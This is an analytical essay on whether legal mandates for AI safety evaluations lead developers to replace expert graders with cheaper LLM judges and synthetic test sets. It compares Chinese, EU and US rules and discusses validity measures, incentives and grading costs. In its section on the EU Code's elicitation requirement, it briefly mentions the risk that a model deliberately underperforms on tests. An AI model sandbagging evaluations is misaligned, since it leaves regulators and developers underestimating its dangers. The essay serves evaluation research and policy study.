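# Do mandatory AI safety evaluations push developers toward cheap automated grading?

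## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model behaves harmfully or could help someone do harm, for example by writing a convincing phishing email or explaining how to culture a pathogen. Developers first ran such tests voluntarily, but some laws now require them. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) noted that the European Union was then the only jurisdiction that obliged developers to evaluate general-purpose models, and that no standards existed for the quality of those evaluations. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, on which the US standards institute NIST requested comments by March 2026, describes consistent practices for valid AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge."

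Developers must test their models before anyone has settled what a good test is, and testing takes time and money. One worry is that they will meet the requirement as cheaply as possible by having language models do work that experts used to do, and that the results will be worse.

An *evaluation mandate* is a law, standard, order or binding commitment that requires a developer to test or review its systems for risk. *Coverage* is how many risks, languages, models and updates a testing programme includes, regardless of the quality of each test. An *automated judge*, also called an "LLM-as-a-judge" or "autograder," is a language model that scores or labels another model's output. An *expert rater* is a person who does the same job and, unlike a typical crowd worker, has relevant professional knowledge. A *synthetic test set* consists of questions written wholly or mostly by a language model.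 *Substitution* means replacing expert grading or expert-written tests with automated ones to meet a mandate.

### The argument as a chain

Spelled out, the hypothesis makes five claims:

1. A mandate raises the coverage a developer has to show.
2. Budgets and release dates do not stretch to match.
3. Developers therefore choose cheaper methods, chiefly automated judges and synthetic test sets.
4. Those methods are less valid than expert work.
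5. Regulators learn less than the volume of testing suggests.

Any of these could be false while the others hold.

Mandatory evaluations may not increase coverage at all. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that existing regulations contain few substantive standards, and that companies generally just need some kind of safety and security policy, which may not have to be detailed. A developer can satisfy a rule like that without running any extra tests. But if a rule does apply across languages and sectors, the work multiplies. Ten risks in 20 languages and five sectors make 1,000 combinations. According to *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), which uses Norwegian as its example, few such combinations have a safety benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule) with answers labelled by people.

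There is better support for the claim that budgets and schedules stay tight, but it doesn't show that mandates are the cause. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that developers scope evaluations to confirm that a model is ready for launch, and that competition shortens the time for adversarial testing. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months but gave testers only days with its newer model o3. The newspaper had eight sources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). This was before the EU's duties on such models applied, so competition can shorten testing even without a legal mandate. A mandate might even ease the pressure by giving a safety team grounds to ask for more money or a later launch.

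A developer short of time can use a language model to grade answers, but it can also have experts grade a smaller sample, or rewrite open questions as multiple choice so that simple code can grade them.

Cheaper grading is not always less valid. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* (Reese and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Bedi and colleagues in which a panel of three language models, grading a wide range of medical tasks, agreed with clinicians more than clinicians agreed with one another. It also cites a mental-health study in which automated judges agreed very little with human raters. Validity may well depend on the subject and on how specific the grading instructions are.

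The claim about regulators can come true regardless of who grades the tests. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the risks named in the EU's AI Act. It warns that a company could report many tests for bias and false statements while leaving whole categories of risk unexamined. Perfect grading would not fix that. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), drawing on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's work on organisations, warns more generally that a well-meant compliance regime can keep the form of a practice while its substance erodes. However, a regulator who receives the judge's error rates along with the score can discount the score accordingly, so large numbers of weak tests need not mislead.

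No study appears to have measured both whether mandates cause developers to switch to automated grading and whether that switch lowers validity. The existing evidence addresses one or the other. Strong evidence for one claim doesn't support the other, because mandates could lead developers to adopt automated judges that work well, and poor judges could spread for reasons unrelated to the law.

### One evaluation, step by step

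Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model helps people commit fraud. The team first has to decide whether a general account of how romance scams work counts as help, or only a script that a scammer could use. It then writes test prompts, say 1,000 requests of the kind a fraudster might type, runs them through the model and stores the answers. A grader labels each answer safe or unsafe, and the team compares the rate of unsafe answers with a threshold it set in advance, perhaps 2%. If the rate is below the threshold, the team can release the model; otherwise the model needs more work.

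Most of these steps involve a judgement that a single percentage doesn't show. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, treat a safety benchmark as a set of prompts plus a scorer. The scorer includes the judge model, its instructions, its rubric (the written grading criteria) and its score scale. They took five benchmarks that all draw their categories of harm from developers' usage policies, collected answers from 13 open models, and graded the same answers with each scorer. On the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, its own scorer marked 97% of the answers unsafe because it treated almost any reply as a failure. A scorer that looks for specific and convincing help marked about 45% unsafe. The strictest scorer, which requires specific harmful details before it marks an answer unsafe, marked about 12%.

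All five scorers graded the same answers. With a threshold of 20%, the average model would fail under four of the scorers and pass under the fifth. All five were automated judges, so the experiment cannot show that people would have done better. Much of the spread comes from different ideas of what "unsafe" means, and two human experts with different rubrics could disagree just as much.

A language model can replace a person at two points in this process. It can write the prompts, for example when a team supplies 20 examples and asks for 1,000 more. It can also grade the answers, using the prompt, the answer and a rubric to produce a label or a score. The two substitutions are independent, so a team can have experts write every prompt and a model grade every answer, or the reverse.

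In programmatic scoring, by contrast, the grader is ordinary code that applies a fixed rule, such as checking whether the model chose option C on a multiple-choice question. The rule gives the same answer the same mark every time, and anyone can read it. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compares code, model and human graders. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it can mark valid answers wrong when they take an unexpected form. Model graders can handle free text, but their marks vary between runs and need calibration against people. Human graders are the standard for comparison, but they are slow and expensive, especially when the task calls for experts.

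The limits of grading by code matter a good deal for safety. A multiple-choice test can show that a model knows which reagent a synthesis needs, but not whether the model would talk a user through the synthesis, which is closer to what a regulator wants to know.

The word "automated" blurs this difference. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies, uses "automated evaluation" for any scoring without direct human judgement of each item, which includes both answer keys and automated judges. It also warns that deciding to automate can create "selection pressure towards constructs that are readily machine-scoreable." A team may start to test what a machine can mark instead of what it set out to measure, which can reduce validity even if the grader makes no mistakes.

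### Validity, reliability and agreement

*Validity* is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion drawn from it, so it depends on both the test and the claim. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but poor evidence that it reasons like a scientist. Likewise, a safety test may support the claim "the model refused 98% of these English-language requests" without supporting the claim "the model is safe to release". To support the second claim, the prompts must resemble what real misusers would type, and the grades must be correct. Tests written by experts can also fail to meet these conditions.

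*Reliability* is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result, right or wrong. A common check for an automated judge is to rerun it on the same answers and see whether its verdicts change. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) note in *Reliability without Validity* that a judge which always preferred the first of two answers would pass this check perfectly. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare such a judge in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* to a thermometer welded to a fixed reading. High repeatability in a safety report is therefore necessary, but far from enough to show that the judge's verdicts are correct.

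Evaluators usually check a judge's labels against expert labels on the same answers. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly unsafe answers that the judge marks unsafe, and *specificity* is the share of truly safe answers that it marks safe. Low sensitivity makes a dangerous model look acceptable. If specificity is low, an acceptable model looks dangerous, and the developer tries to fix problems that don't exist.

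Many reports give one number instead, the percentage of answers on which judge and experts agree. The trouble is that two raters will agree fairly often by luck. *Cohen's kappa* subtracts that luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give the example of two obstetricians who read 20 fetal heart traces and agreed on 17, or 85%. One had called 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%, so they would have agreed by chance on 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55, or about 52%. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.69.

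The correction matters most when the thing to detect is rare, as unsafe answers often are in safety testing. For example, experts might consider 50 of 1,000 answers unsafe. Judge A labels every answer safe. Judge B correctly flags 40 of the 50 unsafe answers and wrongly flags 40 of the 950 safe ones.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers caught (of 50) | 0 | 40 |
| Safe answers wrongly flagged (of 950) | 0 | 40 |
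| Agreement with experts | 95% | 95% |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 80% |
| Specificity | 100% | 95.8% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.59 |
| Reported unsafe rate (true rate 5%) | 0% | 8% |

Both judges agree with the experts on 950 of 1,000 answers. But Judge A's chance agreement is also 95% (0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.95), so the top of the fraction is zero. Judge A is perfectly reliable, since it would give the same labels in each of 100 runs. It would also clear a model whose true unsafe rate is more than double the 2% threshold in the fraud example. A reader given only "95% agreement with experts" could not tell the two judges apart.

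Kappa treats the two raters alike, so it cannot show whether a judge errs by missing harm or by raising false alarms. Sensitivity and specificity are needed to distinguish those errors. All three measures also take the experts' judgments as the reference, and experts differ. In the same hypothetical obstetric example, five experienced doctors each called between 6 and 12 of the 20 traces abnormal. A judge that falls short of perfect agreement with one expert may therefore be doing about as well as a second expert would.

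### Automated judges before the mandates

The main rival explanation for the use of automated judges is that developers wanted them anyway. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives reasons that don't involve a regulator. Chat assistants had begun to produce long, open-ended answers with no single correct form, which made it extremely hard to write a rule-based program to assess them. People could do it, but human evaluation was "exceptionally slow and costly." GPT-4, used as a judge, matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. The task was to pick the more helpful of two chat answers, which is quite different from recognising dangerous chemistry, but the economic case for automated judges applied easily to both.

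Academic work from the same period shows the same habit. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, nearly all of them older than any legal duty to evaluate. Exact matching against a known answer was used in 81.3% of the benchmarks, automated judges in 17.1% and human ratings in 13.0%, with some benchmarks using several methods. Language models had generated test items for 31.2% of them. The figures are weak evidence of how companies graded their own safety tests, because most of these benchmarks measured abilities such as reasoning and academics have tighter budgets than large developers. But they show that machine grading was already more common than human rating in published research before mandates could have had much effect.

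Anthropic gave its customers similar advice. *Empirical performance evaluations*, its undated guide for people building products on Claude, explains that writing questions is typically a one-time cost, whereas grading costs money every time a test is rerun. It tells readers to "Prioritize volume over quality." Another version of the guide recommends many automatically graded questions with a slightly weaker signal over fewer questions graded by hand, and says of human grading, "Avoid if possible." This advice is about testing products and may not describe how Anthropic tests its own models for catastrophic risks. But it recommends, solely for cost and speed, the same trade of depth for breadth that the hypothesis attributes to mandates.

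An automated judge in a developer's safety report is weak evidence that a mandate led the developer to use it, since a developer under no legal duty would quite likely use one too. Stronger evidence would be a change after the duty takes effect, such as experts no longer grading a test they used to grade, or automated grading spreading faster among developers the law covers than among those it doesn't. Even then, the mandate might only have sped up a shift that was already under way.

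## What evaluation laws and standards require

How freely a developer can switch to cheaper grading depends on how much testing a mandate requires, which grading methods it allows, and what proof of the tests' quality it requires. China's national standard specifies both the amount of testing and the method. The European Union's rules contain little on either, but a good deal on the quality of the tests. State laws in the US mostly require developers to publish what they do.

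### China: question quotas and a minimum of human checking

China's standard GB/T 45654-2025 (Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. It mainly targets generative AI services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. The "T" in its number means it is recommended rather than compulsory, but providers have good reason to follow it because it supports the filing process through which they register such services with the authorities. The main text sets the pass mark, and an appendix labelled "for Reference" contains the question quotas and test methods.

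Under that appendix, a provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 types of risk. Seventeen concern content that breaches "socialist core values," such as incitement to subvert the state, or content that discriminates, for instance by gender or region. Each of these needs at least 50 questions. The other 14, which include defamation, leaks of trade secrets and inaccurate answers from medical services, need at least 20 each. None of the 31 specifically concerns help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, which are central to the European rules.

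The quotas add up to 1,130 of the minimum 2,000 questions, so the provider can choose the subjects of the other 870. The bank must cover every language and medium the service supports, but the minimum applies to the whole bank, so adding a second language doesn't raise it. The provider must update the bank at least monthly, though the standard doesn't set a number of new questions. Two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each test refusals. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer, including some about Chinese history, culture and beliefs.

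To pass, a model must give answers free of all 31 risks to at least 90% of the sampled questions. The questions probe sensitive subjects, so a 10% failure rate doesn't mean that 10% of everyday answers are unsafe. But the pass mark applies to all the risks combined. If one type of risk has 50 questions in a bank of 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A model could fail all 25 and still score 97.5% if it answered everything else safely. Passing is therefore some evidence of a model's overall behaviour on the bank, but very little evidence of how it handles any particular risk.

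In the reference method, people grade the model's answers to at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions. Assessors also draw a sample of at least 1,000 questions and check the answers using "technical means such as keywords and classification models." The standard defines a classification model as a machine-learning model that sorts inputs into categories, which would include a language model that labels answers safe or unsafe. The standard therefore allows automated judges, but as a supplement to human grading. The model being tested has to reach 90% in both checks, so a lenient automated judge can't pass a model that human graders have failed.

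The method relies on people alone to assess refusals. They check at least 300 questions from each of the two smaller banks. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. In total, people must grade at least 1,600 answers. At two minutes per answer, that takes about 53 hours, or less than two weeks for one person. Images and audio would take longer. Even so, a minimum of human grading need not cost much, at least for risks that a layperson with some training can recognise.

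The human graders don't have to be experts, though, because the method sets no qualifications for the people who check a model's answers. The standard requires training and tests for people who label *training* data, and a second person must review their labels, but these rules don't cover the graders. For the graders, the provider only has to write down procedures and criteria for recognising each type of risk.

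The method also does not require anyone to compare the two sets of grades. Two random samples of 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 would share about 500 questions. If the provider used the same stored answers for both checks, it could estimate the sensitivity and specificity of its automated judge with almost no extra work. For training data, the Standardization Administration of China set a pass mark of 96% for manual checks and 98% for technical ones. It may have set the higher mark because it expected machines to overlook some bad content, but it gave no reason in the text.

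Section 5.1 creates a separate risk to validity. One measure it suggests for making a model safer is to build a bank of "safety risk" test questions, optimise the model on them, and then retest it. If a provider used the same questions in the final assessment, the model could do well on them without being equally safe on new ones. The standard has different names for the two banks, but neither section 5.1 nor the instructions for building and using the assessment bank require a provider to keep them apart. Monthly updates would help if the new questions were not close variants of the old ones.

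The standard also doesn't specify who writes the questions. A provider that follows the reference method can't save much on grading, but it could have a language model write most of the question bank and revise it every month. If this mandate leads providers to replace human work with automation, they are more likely to use synthetic test sets than to eliminate human graders.

The standard's English translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, say it is unclear how enforceable the more stringent measures are, given fierce competition and rapid model releases in China.

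### The EU: demands for quality, few numbers

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk," which are highly capable models whose harms could spread widely across the EU. Providers must evaluate these models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art." They must also conduct and document adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. The article doesn't set a number of tests, a pass mark or a rule on who or what grades the answers, and it doesn't mention validity.

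The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al.) supplies much of the missing detail in its chapter on safety and security. Signing the Code is optional. A provider can demonstrate compliance by other means, but under Article 55 the Commission then assesses whether those means are adequate.

A developer that follows the Code carries out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. The assessment must cover four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer must also look for other systemic risks and assess any it finds. It repeats the process when changes to the model or new evidence seriously undermine its earlier conclusions, and it generally updates its report on its most capable models every six months. The developer therefore has more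 to assess as the number of risks and releases grows, but it decides how many questions or tasks each risk needs.

Between full assessments, developers run "lighter-touch" evaluations at points they choose in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. These don't have to meet the Code's quality requirements. The Code gives "automated evaluations" as an example but doesn't define the phrase, so it presumably covers both multiple-choice tests with an answer key and free-text tests graded by a language model.

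The chapter has no rule on automated grading in the full assessment. A related reporting duty requires a developer to describe how it uses a model in the "evaluation of models," so a model's use as an automated judge should appear in that model's own report.

#### What counts as a rigorous evaluation

Appendix 3 of the Code requires evaluations in full assessments to have "high scientific and technical rigour," which consists of internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the results are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting" and free from methodological flaws that could undermine them. External validity means developers can use the results as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility, which is close to reliability, means the same data, methods and conditions produce consistent results.

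An automated judge that missed half of all dangerous answers would plainly violate the requirement of internal validity. It is less clear how a developer must show that its judge is better than that. The Code's examples of evidence include large samples, tests of statistical significance, repeated runs under different conditions and keeping test data out of training. They also include steps against biased labelling, especially in evaluations with human annotators, such as reporting how well graders agree with one another. None of the examples involves comparing an automated judge with experts. The AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, could reasonably ask for such a comparison under the general definition of internal validity, but a developer couldn't learn that from the examples.

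Appendix 3 also requires tests to bring out what the model can really do, which the Code calls *elicitation*. Accurate grading alone doesn't ensure this. If a model fails a hacking task because it lacks the right software tools, a grader will correctly record a failure, but the developer will still underestimate the danger. Developers must therefore be at least as skilled at elicitation as the people likely to misuse the model, and must minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms.

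Evaluators need both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. As evidence of these, the Code suggests a doctorate or equivalent research experience, a published evaluation method, or three years of relevant work. Evaluators also need adequate staff, computing power and time, and the Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods. A developer that allowed only a few days, as the Financial Times reported OpenAI did for o3, would have trouble showing that it met this standard. Safety teams can cite these provisions when they ask for more time and staff.

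But these qualifications apply to the team as a whole, not to whoever labels each answer. A virologist could write a rubric and a language model could apply it to 10,000 answers, and the team would still be qualified. Whether the grades were valid would depend on how well the model followed the rubric.

#### When outside evaluators can stay away

Independent outside evaluators normally have to test the model too. A developer can go without them if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint anyone suitable. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

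A developer can also go without them if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference can be a model that went on sale before the Code appeared, or one that has since been through a full assessment. The developer must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model's scores on relevant "light-weight benchmarks" must be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin. These benchmarks measure capability, so a lower score suggests less danger. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

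This exemption is probably the Code's clearest opening for substitution, because a cheap test helps decide whether an expensive one takes place. It applies only to models that pose no more risk than an earlier one, so it shouldn't affect the evaluation of a developer's most capable new model. But if the benchmarks underestimate that model, it could be exempted by mistake.

#### What the regulator gets to see

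Before release, a developer must describe to the AI Office how it ran and scored each relevant evaluation. It must also supply all relevant results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, or more if the Office asks. Five samples are enough to show what kind of test was run, but too few to measure the grader's accuracy. If an automated judge gets one answer in five wrong, experts regrading five samples would have a 33% chance of finding no mistakes. The Office's power to request more samples is therefore more useful for checking a judge than the five-sample minimum.

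The Code's standard for quality also changes over time. It defines "best practice" as whatever methods providers of such models accept as best at a given moment. If all of them relied on automated judges, those judges could become best practice without anyone showing that they were accurate. But the Code mostly requires the "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research beyond best practice. The AI Office could use that definition to insist on better methods. A developer with good validation data could also cite the Code in favour of automated judges, since it encourages more efficient methods that achieve equal or better safety.

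### Enforcement in the EU since August 2026

Article 55 has applied since August 2025. The Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that would be €300 million, probably far more than it would save by replacing expert graders. But the fine can protect the quality of evaluations only if the regulator can recognise a poor one.

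Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office conduct its own evaluation of a model when the provider's information is not enough to assess compliance, or when the office wants to investigate systemic risks. The office can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, lets the Commission demand any level of access that a provider's own employees have, including to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and to the computers that host it. The Commission can make the provider switch off logging that would record the evaluators' work, which should make it harder for the provider to collect their questions. When it judges whether an expert is independent, it must consider any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. In urgent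 cases it can keep a model off the market while it investigates, if there is initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

The regulation's chapter on evaluations covers access to models and the choice of experts. It has no rule on how those experts should grade answers or how accurate their grades must be. The Commission's own evaluators could also use automated judges, which would raise the same questions about validity as when a developer uses them.

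The EU's AI Office will probably read far more test reports than it can check by experiment. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit's staff at 36. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office and national authorities. The Office's first formal step was to request information in writing. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the initial requests to 24 August 2026 and notes that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

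### US states: duties to publish

A law can require developers to run evaluations, or to publish which evaluations they ran and the results. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) mainly requires developers to publish this information.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind it in *Trust but Verify*. Companies have much of the relevant expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies can check their claims. One aim is to produce more evidence about AI risks before lawmakers commit to stricter rules.

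The main documents are a large developer's framework for handling catastrophic risks and its reports on its models. New York's RAISE Act now requires the same frameworks and reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The reports must include the results of assessments under the framework and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can meet the latter requirement by saying so.

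Rules that require publication may still lead to more testing. A developer with nothing to report would look careless, and outside researchers can criticise a weak method once they know about it. But the developer decides what to promise. If its framework allows a language model to grade the answers, the developer can use one and still keep its promise. The pressure to test more widely is also weaker than in China, because no one has to fill a quota of questions.

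New York's bill was originally more demanding. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes a memorandum in which Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity." She signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments of March 2026 brought it into line with California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, which the department might use to specify how developers should test, but it is not required to do so.

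Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires an independent audit. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the act very similar to the other two laws in scope and substance, with the audit as a prominent exception. It describes an audit of AI models, whereas *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual audit of the developer's compliance.

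An evaluator under the EU Code puts questions to a model and judges the answers, while a compliance auditor might only confirm that the developer ran the tests it had promised. Such an auditor could approve a programme whose automated judge missed most of the harmful answers. A good auditor might ask how the developer knows that its judge works. Whether auditors will have to ask this matters for validity, and there is time to settle it because the framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

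Singer and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that the federal government was still grappling with similar questions. They also argued that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem, which suggests they don't consider disclosure enough in the long run.

### Comparing the rules

The Chinese text clearly supports the claim that mandates raise coverage, because it sets numerical requirements. The EU rules offer some support, since new risks and new releases create more work. In the US states, the effect on coverage depends largely on what each developer promises.

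All of these regimes legally allow developers to replace human graders with automated ones, though the Chinese standard limits this the most. That doesn't show that mandates cause the replacement, but researchers might be able to test this by looking for changes in grading after the EU duties began in August 2025, after enforcement began a year later, or after the Illinois audits begin in 2028. Finding developers to compare with would be difficult. Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three state laws as a de facto national standard, because developers of the most advanced models will operate in those states as well as nationwide. Many of the same companies also sell in Europe. Chinese providers might make a better comparison, since the Chinese standard gives them a reason to keep human graders that the other regimes don't, but differences in wages and in the kinds of risk tested could explain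 much of any gap.

| Rule | Legal force | Amount of testing | Grading method | Proof of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended; supports filing | At least 2,000 questions on 31 risks; monthly updates | People check at least 1,000 answers; technical check of at least 1,000 | Written criteria for each risk; no accuracy check for automated judges |
| EU: Article 55 and Code of Practice | Article binding; Code optional | Full assessment before release; no minimum number of questions | Developer chooses, but must include open-ended testing | Validity, reproducibility, qualified teams and outside evaluators, with exemptions |
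| California and New York | Binding; New York from January 2027 | Developer decides in its framework | Developer chooses | Published results and extent of outside involvement |
| Illinois | Binding; framework and audits from January 2028 | Developer decides in its framework | Developer chooses | Published results and annual independent compliance audit |

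## Why a coverage requirement could favour cheap grading

When an employer rewards the part of a job that is easy to count, workers may neglect the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built an economic model of this problem, which applies fairly directly to safety testing. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' scores on tests of basic skills. Critics of such schemes feared that teachers would do less to encourage curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't measure. A factory that pays by the piece has a similar problem if it can count output but can't check quality.

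### The multitask model

Suppose a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which the school can measure, and higher-order thinking, which it can't. The school pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured results. In the model, the best bonus rate is

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma_1^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

$B_1$ is what the school gains from a little more effort on basic skills, and $B_2$ is what it gains from a little more effort on thinking. $C_{12}$ is how much extra effort on one task raises the teacher's cost of extra effort on the other. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ are how quickly each task gets harder as the teacher does more of it. The denominator lowers the bonus if the teacher dislikes risk ($r$) and the test scores are noisy ($\sigma_1^2$).

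The numerator matters most. When a bonus makes the teacher spend one more hour on basic skills, the time spent on thinking falls by $C_{12}/C_{22}$ hours. Suppose that ratio is 0.5 and an hour on thinking is worth three times as much to the school as an hour on basic skills. If an hour on basic skills is worth 1, each extra hour on them gains the school 1 and loses it 1.5, so the school would do better to pay a flat wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom use similar reasoning to explain why homeowners rarely pay builders a bonus for finishing on time. The builder would hurry, and the homeowner has no good way to measure care.

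In safety testing, the regulator is in the school's position and the developer is in the teacher's. The regulator can easily count the tests but would find it hard to check whether the grading is valid. A rule that rewards the number of tests would therefore lead the developer to run more of them and grade them less carefully.

This argument assumes that the regulator rewards volume, which China's question quotas do much more clearly than the EU rules. It also assumes that the regulator cannot judge the grading, but the EU's AI Office can ask for more sample answers or run its own tests. Finally, it assumes that the developer has little reason of its own to want accurate grades. A developer that releases a dangerous model may face lawsuits and lose customers, so it would probably keep some expert grading anyway. The economic model allows for this, since its workers do some work without a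 bonus.

The weakest assumption is that increasing volume makes validity harder to achieve. This is true if a team has a fixed budget and six weeks until release. But a virologist who writes a detailed rubric makes it easier both to run more tests and to grade them correctly. In that case $C_{12}$ is negative and the conclusion reverses, because a reward for volume also encourages better grading.

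Under a quota, unlike a bonus, the developer gains nothing from tests beyond the minimum. If it can meet the quota cheaply, it can spend the rest of its budget on experts. The damage to validity should be greatest when meeting the quota uses up most of the budget.

### What grading costs

Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six clinicians and five language models grade answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. The clinicians cost $9.17 per answer. The most expensive automated judge, a Claude model, cost about $0.12, or 75 times less. Automated judges were also much faster in Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, which compared them with clinicians at evaluating summaries of patients' records. The clinicians needed about 600 seconds per summary, while OpenAI's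 o3-mini needed 22 seconds and cost 5 cents.

Other experts cost more. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,069 judgements of legal work from 51 lawyers, who spent 242 hours on them. The paper values that time at $48,500, or about $16 per judgement, although some of the lawyers worked for free. It uses a rate of $1,000 an hour for lawyers from large firms and $125 for the others. Scoring an answer against a rubric took a median of 4.7 minutes, which comes to about $79 at the higher rate and $10 at the lower. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) assumes that medical experts cost $500 an hour and take five minutes per label, which comes to about $42 a label.

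The lawyers worked faster when they only had to choose the better of two answers, which took 1.9 minutes. Their choices also matched the researchers' intended quality ranking much more closely than the rubric scores did (a rank correlation of 0.91 against 0.15), though much of that advantage may be because the better answers tended to be longer. A regulator also can't use such choices to determine what share of answers is unsafe. Still, a developer may be able to save money on experts without replacing them.

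Crowd workers in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) labelled TikTok comments for hate speech at 8.3 cents each, compared with 0.1 cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The cost ratio is about the same as for the clinicians in Rwanda, but the saving is only 8 cents per label instead of $9. A developer therefore has far more to gain from replacing experts, whose knowledge matters most for risks such as biological weapons.

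These prices leave out the work of setting up a judge. Someone has to write its instructions, and experts should label a sample to check it. If that costs $5,000, and experts charge $50 a label while the judge charges one cent, the judge becomes cheaper at about 100 answers. A developer with a 50-question test would save money by using experts. A mandate that requires 2,000 questions would give even a developer that wasn't trying to cut corners a strong financial reason to automate.

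### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A developer tests a model for 31 types of risk, the number in the Chinese standard, and the true unsafe rate is 5% for each. An automated judge with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity labels 1,000 answers per risk. It flags 80% of the unsafe answers and 5% of the safe ones, so it reports an unsafe rate of

$$0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0875$$

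or 8.75%, which is 3.75 percentage points too high. More answers won't help. With a million of them, the judge would make the same mistakes in the same proportions, and the result would only settle more firmly on 8.75%.

Experts who always label correctly don't have this bias, but they can label only a few answers, so chance affects their result more. The variance of an estimate from $n$ expert labels is $0.05 \times 0.95/n$, or $0.0475/n$. *Mean squared error*, the average squared distance from the truth, includes both bias and variance. With unlimited judge labels, it is $0.0375^2$, or about 0.0014. The experts match that with about 34 labels.

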